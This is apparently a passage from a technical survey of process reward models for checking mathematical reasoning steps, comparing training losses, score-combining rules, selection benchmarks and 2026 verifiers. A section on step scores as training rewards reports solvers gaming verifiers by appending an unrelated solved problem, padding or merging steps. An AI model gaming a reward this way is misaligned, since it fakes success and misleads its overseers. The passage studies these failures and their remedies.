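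With either method, balancing prevents the model from learning how common invalid steps are. Calibrating on a natural sample of steps can correct this for a classifier, but for a pair-trained model, calibration would also have to account for a different constant at every prefix.

### Tests on the same data

Agrawal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of pair and classification losses. They took Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which already classified steps, and trained it further on the same steps with one loss or the other. On PRMBench, the original model missed 69.3% of invalid steps. Further training with the classification loss lowered this to 67.3%, and training with the pair loss lowered it to 61.8%.

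That comparison doesn't include false alarms, which matter because a stricter threshold would also have reduced the misses. The paper's broader results give both rates. The full method, PRISM, adds the pairs made from later steps and trains on easy pairs before hard ones.

| Further training | Invalid steps flagged | Valid steps flagged | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 4.6% | 65.5 |
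| Pairs, 12,000 | 38.9% | 7.6% | 67.0 |
| Classification, 132,000 pairs' worth of steps | 33.5% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 52.9% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

PRISM finds many more errors than the original model, but it also flags almost three times as many valid steps. If about 16% of steps are invalid, as in PRMBench, F1 on invalid steps rises from roughly 0.39 to 0.48, while the precision of the flags (the share of flagged steps that are invalid) falls from about 55% to 44%. The precision reported in the paper rises because it is the share of accepted steps that are valid.

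Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM has a better trade-off than the original model across thresholds, so its gain doesn't come only from being stricter. They also offer a proof that pair training gives fewer misses than classification at the same false-alarm rate. But they assume that pair training raises the scores of valid steps and lowers those of invalid ones by the same amount, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion.

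On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, the advantage disappears. After the last training round in the published table, the average first-error score over the benchmark's four parts went from 73.0 to 72.3. Here the training seems mainly to have made the model stricter, since accuracy on flawed OlympiadBench solutions rose from 54.6% to 58.5% but accuracy on flawless ones fell from 85.5% to 72.6%.

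Two features of the method limit how far these results apply to pair training in general. The first is that the model's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is therefore largest when the better step scores 1 and the worse one scores 0, which restricts the free constant in a way that unbounded scores would not. Even so, the paper treats scores of 0.85 for a correct step and 0.80 for a subtly wrong one as mostly a success because the order is right, although a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the error.

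The researchers also discarded pairs that the original model ranked in the wrong order or scored less than 0.1 apart. This left 12,000 of the 26,000 pairs from human labels. Misranked pairs can make training unstable, but they are also the clearest examples of errors the model needs to learn to recognise.

He et al. found that verifiers trained on pairs beat classifiers when choosing among 64 solutions. When Mistral-7B generated the solutions, their method reached 82.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% for Math-Shepherd, and used 22.7% as much training data. With the stronger WizardMath-7B, the gap narrowed to 90.1% against 89.2%.

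Li and Li trained their classifier and their ranking model on the same share of the data, and varied that share. With a quarter of the data, both models chose worse solutions than a single random sample. With three quarters, the ranking model beat the classifier by 4 to 7 points when choosing among 128 solutions.

*rStar-Math* (2025) trained a preference model on steps to avoid assigning them exact scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) tests that idea by using the same tree-search values both as numerical targets and to form pairs after a shared prefix. The labels therefore come from the same source, but the test measures the accuracy of a guided search on 100 problems. With so few problems, the margin of error on each accuracy can be about ten percentage points. The result also concerns how well a model chooses between steps, not how well it judges whether a given step is correct.

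## Using step scores to choose solutions and train models

To choose among finished solutions or to reward a solver in training, developers have to combine the scores of many steps into one number.

### Combining step scores

The three usual rules take the lowest step score, the product of all the step scores or the score of the last step. Here are invented scores for three solutions to the same problem:

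| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for each of six steps | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Ranking by the minimum step score puts A first, since it has no weak step. Ranking by the product puts B first, largely because B is short and every extra step multiplies the total by a number below 1. Ranking by the last step's score puts C first, despite the doubtful step in the middle.

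If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is valid. If the scores are prefix values, each one already estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, so multiplying them counts that chance several times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score instead. A correct solution to a hard problem might have prefix values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and a wrong one 0.4, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. Choosing by the minimum would select the wrong solution, because the correct one has a low first value that reflects the difficulty of the problem.

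In their experiments, the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for models trained on human or language-model judgements. But when they tested three rollout-trained models from other teams, the product gave more correct answers than the last step: 64.2% against 64.1%, 64.2% against 63.9%, and 64.9% against 63.1%.

Self-correction is another reason to score a solution by its last step rather than by its minimum step score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If the solution so far is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, the probability that the solution is valid falls to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If the following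 step corrects the mistake, with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, the probability rises to 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91. The last-step rule therefore scores the solution 0.91, while the minimum rule scores it 0.19.

Some researchers, including Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *SAPO*, average the step scores. An average can hide an error in a long solution. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 average 0.901, slightly more than solution A.

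Scores from preference training can be negative, so developers would have to add them rather than multiply them. The arbitrary constant that this training leaves in the scores then matters even within one problem. Suppose one solution has three steps that score 1 and another has five that score 0.5. Their sums are 3 and 2.5. Adding 1 to every score makes the sums 6 and 7.5, which reverses the choice. Choosing by the lowest or last score would still favor the first solution. Training on pairs of steps leaves a different constant for every prefix, so none of these rules is reliable. For a model trained on pairs of whole solutions, the last score is the natural choice because the loss trains only that score directly.

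### Does better step checking give better selection?

Song and colleagues compared seven process reward models on PRMBench, their benchmark of solutions with inserted errors, and on best-of-eight selection. The selection figures are averages over MATH and OlympiadBench.

| Model | PRMBench score | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |
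| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |

The standard deviation is 6.40 points for the benchmark scores and 0.81 for selection. The rank correlation between them is −0.05. The researchers used Somers' D, which here is the number of pairs of models that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Seven models form 21 pairs, so −0.05 corresponds to ten agreements and eleven disagreements. (The two scores of 54.2 presumably differ before rounding.)

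Song and colleagues conclude that the models miss errors in solutions with right answers. Selection gives full credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is flawed, so a strict step checker may gain nothing from being strict. This should matter only when every candidate with a right answer has flawed reasoning, because otherwise a perfect checker would pick a flawless candidate and get the answer right. On Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions with correct answers contain an error. If errors were independent and two of eight candidates had right answers, both would be flawed about a quarter of the time. This would hardly ever happen on easy problems.

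Eight samples also leave limited room for models to differ, because on many problems the answers are all right or all wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single sample was correct 57.4% of the time and at least one of eight was correct 72.8% of the time, so even a perfect selector could gain only 15.4 points. But Song and colleagues' models were 13 to 15 points below the 88.0% that a perfect selector would have reached, so this limit can't be the whole explanation.

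The comparison also covers only seven models, which is too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship. If the two rankings were unrelated, 95% of comparisons this size would give a correlation between about −0.6 and +0.6. Leaving out Math-Shepherd alone would raise the correlation from −0.05 to +0.20.

### Selection and the drift towards judging outcomes

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in which they trained the same base model on different sets of step labels. The selection column is an average over seven test sets.

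| Step labels | Training solutions | Correct answers, best of eight | First-error score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels from PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The top three rows rank in the opposite order in the last two columns. The selection gap is small, though, and about two thirds of the one-point difference between rollouts and human labels comes from one test set, Minerva Math. None of the four models matched a majority vote over the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

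The researchers attribute the reversal to the models' tendency to accept flawed solutions with right answers. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. When the published results for its four parts are pooled, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 14% of them, Skywork-PRM-7B in 17% and the model trained on human labels in 33%. In best-of-N selection, accepting these solutions does no harm and may help.

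Zhang and colleagues also found that four existing models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the final step largely determines which solution is chosen. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers optimising for best-of-N selection, which gradually turns a model that checks steps into one that judges answers. The training labels may contribute just as much. Math-Shepherd's labels come from rollouts, and two of the other models learned from labels on whole solutions, so training favoured lower scores from all three when a wrong answer appeared.

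Their remedy is to drop the training solutions on which rollouts and a language model disagree. The model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements, and performance at selecting solutions hardly changed. A larger experiment filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. Hard labels then gave clearly better results than soft ones, although the two had performed similarly before filtering.

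The final models improved on both measures. The 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly 67.6% of the time, had a first-error score of 73.5 and located 56% of the errors in solutions that reached right answers. Across the paper's eleven process reward models, the correlation between selection accuracy and first-error score is +0.45, calculated as in Song and colleagues' comparison. It drops to +0.17 without the team's two new models.

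However, a reward model can choose solutions well without checking steps well. An outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the new process reward model of the same size, although their scores for finding the first error were 38.9 and 78.3, respectively. With 64 candidates, on a slightly different group of tests, the outcome model chose correctly 60.5% of the time and the process model 59.2%.

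*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* separates the effects of step labels and final-answer labels by training versions of its model on one kind or both. The table compares these versions. In guided search, the model ranks unfinished solutions and the solver continues only the best. The last column shows the solver's accuracy after training with the model's scores as rewards.

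| Labels | Best-of-N | Guided search | ProcessBench | Solver after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 | 59.8% |
| Answers only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 | 61.6% |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 | 65.4% |

Adding step labels to answer labels raised the first-error score by 9.6 points but improved best-of-N selection by only 0.2 points. It improved guided search by 2.7 points and training by 3.8, so best-of-N tests can fail to show an improvement that matters for search and training.

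Chen and colleagues tracked step accuracy and best-of-N accuracy while a solver and its verifier trained together. In each round, the verifier scores the steps of new solutions and marks the step where the score falls most as the likely first error. The method checks this guess with rollouts from just before and after that step, then trains the next verifier on the corrected labels. For a solver with half a billion parameters, step accuracy rose steadily for all the process reward models, but best-of-N accuracy eventually fell for every verifier, including the outcome reward model.

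The researchers conclude that best-of-N is an unreliable test of step checking. But flawed solutions with right answers can't fully explain the divergence, because the researchers removed most such solutions from their step test. Another possible explanation is that the candidates for selection, which came from the solver itself, became harder to tell apart as the solver changed, while the step test stayed the same. The result also covers only one very small solver.

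Selection results differ when graders judge the whole argument. *LeanPRM* tested two verifiers with 4 billion parameters on proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier trained on Lean-based labels chose better proofs as the number of candidates grew, while the one trained on PRM800K stayed close to random choice. The Lean-trained verifier was also better at grading such proofs, but worse on ProcessBench. Better checking can thus improve selection when the checking is tested on work similar to the task and a lucky answer earns no credit.

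### Step scores as a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a solver more likely to write whatever earned a high reward, so a verifier's mistakes change which solutions the solver produces next. Missed errors are therefore more dangerous in training than in choosing among solutions.

Suppose the verifier misses a false step in 1% of a solver's solutions and gives them a reward of 1, while all the others receive 0.5. Best-of-N selection with eight candidates encounters such a solution only about 8% of the time. Training with a penalty for drift from the original solver has an optimum that multiplies each solution's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, as in the derivation of direct preference optimisation. With β = 0.1, the share of false solutions grows from 1% to about 60%.

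A false alarm has the opposite effect. If the same 1% of solutions used a valid but unusual method and received a reward of 0, they would almost disappear. This loss is small unless some problems require that method. False alarms do much more harm when they affect a common method, because the solver then learns to avoid sound reasoning.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a solution with a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. A process reward model scored the step 0.973, and the search ended with a wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on such scores can teach a solver to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

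A solver can also exploit the rule for combining scores. The textbook defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Ten steps with probability 0.9 then total −1.05, less than the −0.69 for a single step with probability 0.5, so the solver can increase its reward by writing fewer steps. If the reward were the sum of the probabilities, the totals would be 9 and 0.5, and the solver could increase its reward by writing more steps.

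Rahman and colleagues saw solvers exploit rewards in three ways:

- **Adding a solved problem.** Solvers attached an unrelated problem they could solve to the end of a failed solution, and the verifier judged that instead. Two kinds of verifier gave almost perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training updates, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.
- **Splitting steps.** One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. If the verifier flags two steps in each version, the extra steps raise the reward by about 0.02, which is enough to matter when training compares otherwise equal solutions.
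- **Merging steps.** Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, and solvers learned to put the whole solution into one step.

Requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it stopped the first trick. Liu and colleagues list PURE as a remedy for the changes in step count. It credits a step with the lowest of the later scores instead of their sum, so extra easy steps can't raise the credit.

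With the format requirement, Rahman and colleagues' solver averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems when its rewards came from a verifier that wrote out its reasoning, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded only for final answers that matched the reference answers. The lead was about the same when they averaged over 16 attempts per problem. However, the verifier's reward was its overall verdict after checking every step, not a combination of step scores.

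*VeriGate* (2026) addresses how to add step scores without losing the reliability of answer checking. Its strategy, as applied in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, is to use step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem has a wrong answer. Answer checking can't help in that case because it gives all the solutions the same reward.

| Reward when every answer is wrong | Solver's average accuracy |
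|---|---|
| No training | 59.2% |
| None (answer checking only) | 63.0% |
| Ordinary model trained on step labels | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.3% |
| Model with break and repair probabilities | 65.4% |

Even in this limited role, the ordinary step-trained model eliminated the entire gain from training. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is much better at checking steps, added only 0.3 points.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess an answer and then verify it, since the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper doesn't test this by varying the training.

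### Other ways of checking in 2026

In October 2026, *LeanPRM* compared small verifiers that write out their reasoning with four general reasoning models that had no special training as verifiers. The columns for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded Olympiad proofs, show balanced accuracy on whole solutions.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, first-error score | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
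|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean-based labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

(The value of 37.1 is below chance partly because unreadable responses count as wrong.)

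On ProcessBench, the small verifier trained on PRM800K is within two points of the best general model, but on Olympiad proofs it trails the general models by 24 to 28 points. ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers well. None of the four general models reached the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024, probably because of doubtful labels and differences in prompts and in how strictly the models treat missing justifications. Small verifiers are still attractive for checking millions of solutions because they take little compute to run, but the general models are clearly more accurate on hard proofs.

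General models still depend heavily on their instructions. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject correct proofs. The smaller models mainly erred by accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument as their own check, or filled in a missing justification without noting the gap.

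Specialised prompts reduced this problem. Naik and colleagues combined 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The required number of votes is itself a threshold, which the researchers chose using graded proofs.

Proof checkers like Lean avoid such errors of judgement, but Naik and colleagues note that automatic translation from prose still struggles with ambiguities and unstated assumptions. In an early audit of the *LeanPRM* data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs whose formal versions had passed, but found no error in 20 of 47 that the pipeline had labelled incorrect. A successful check is therefore strong evidence that every step is valid, provided the formal proof matches the prose, while a failed check is much weaker evidence of an error.
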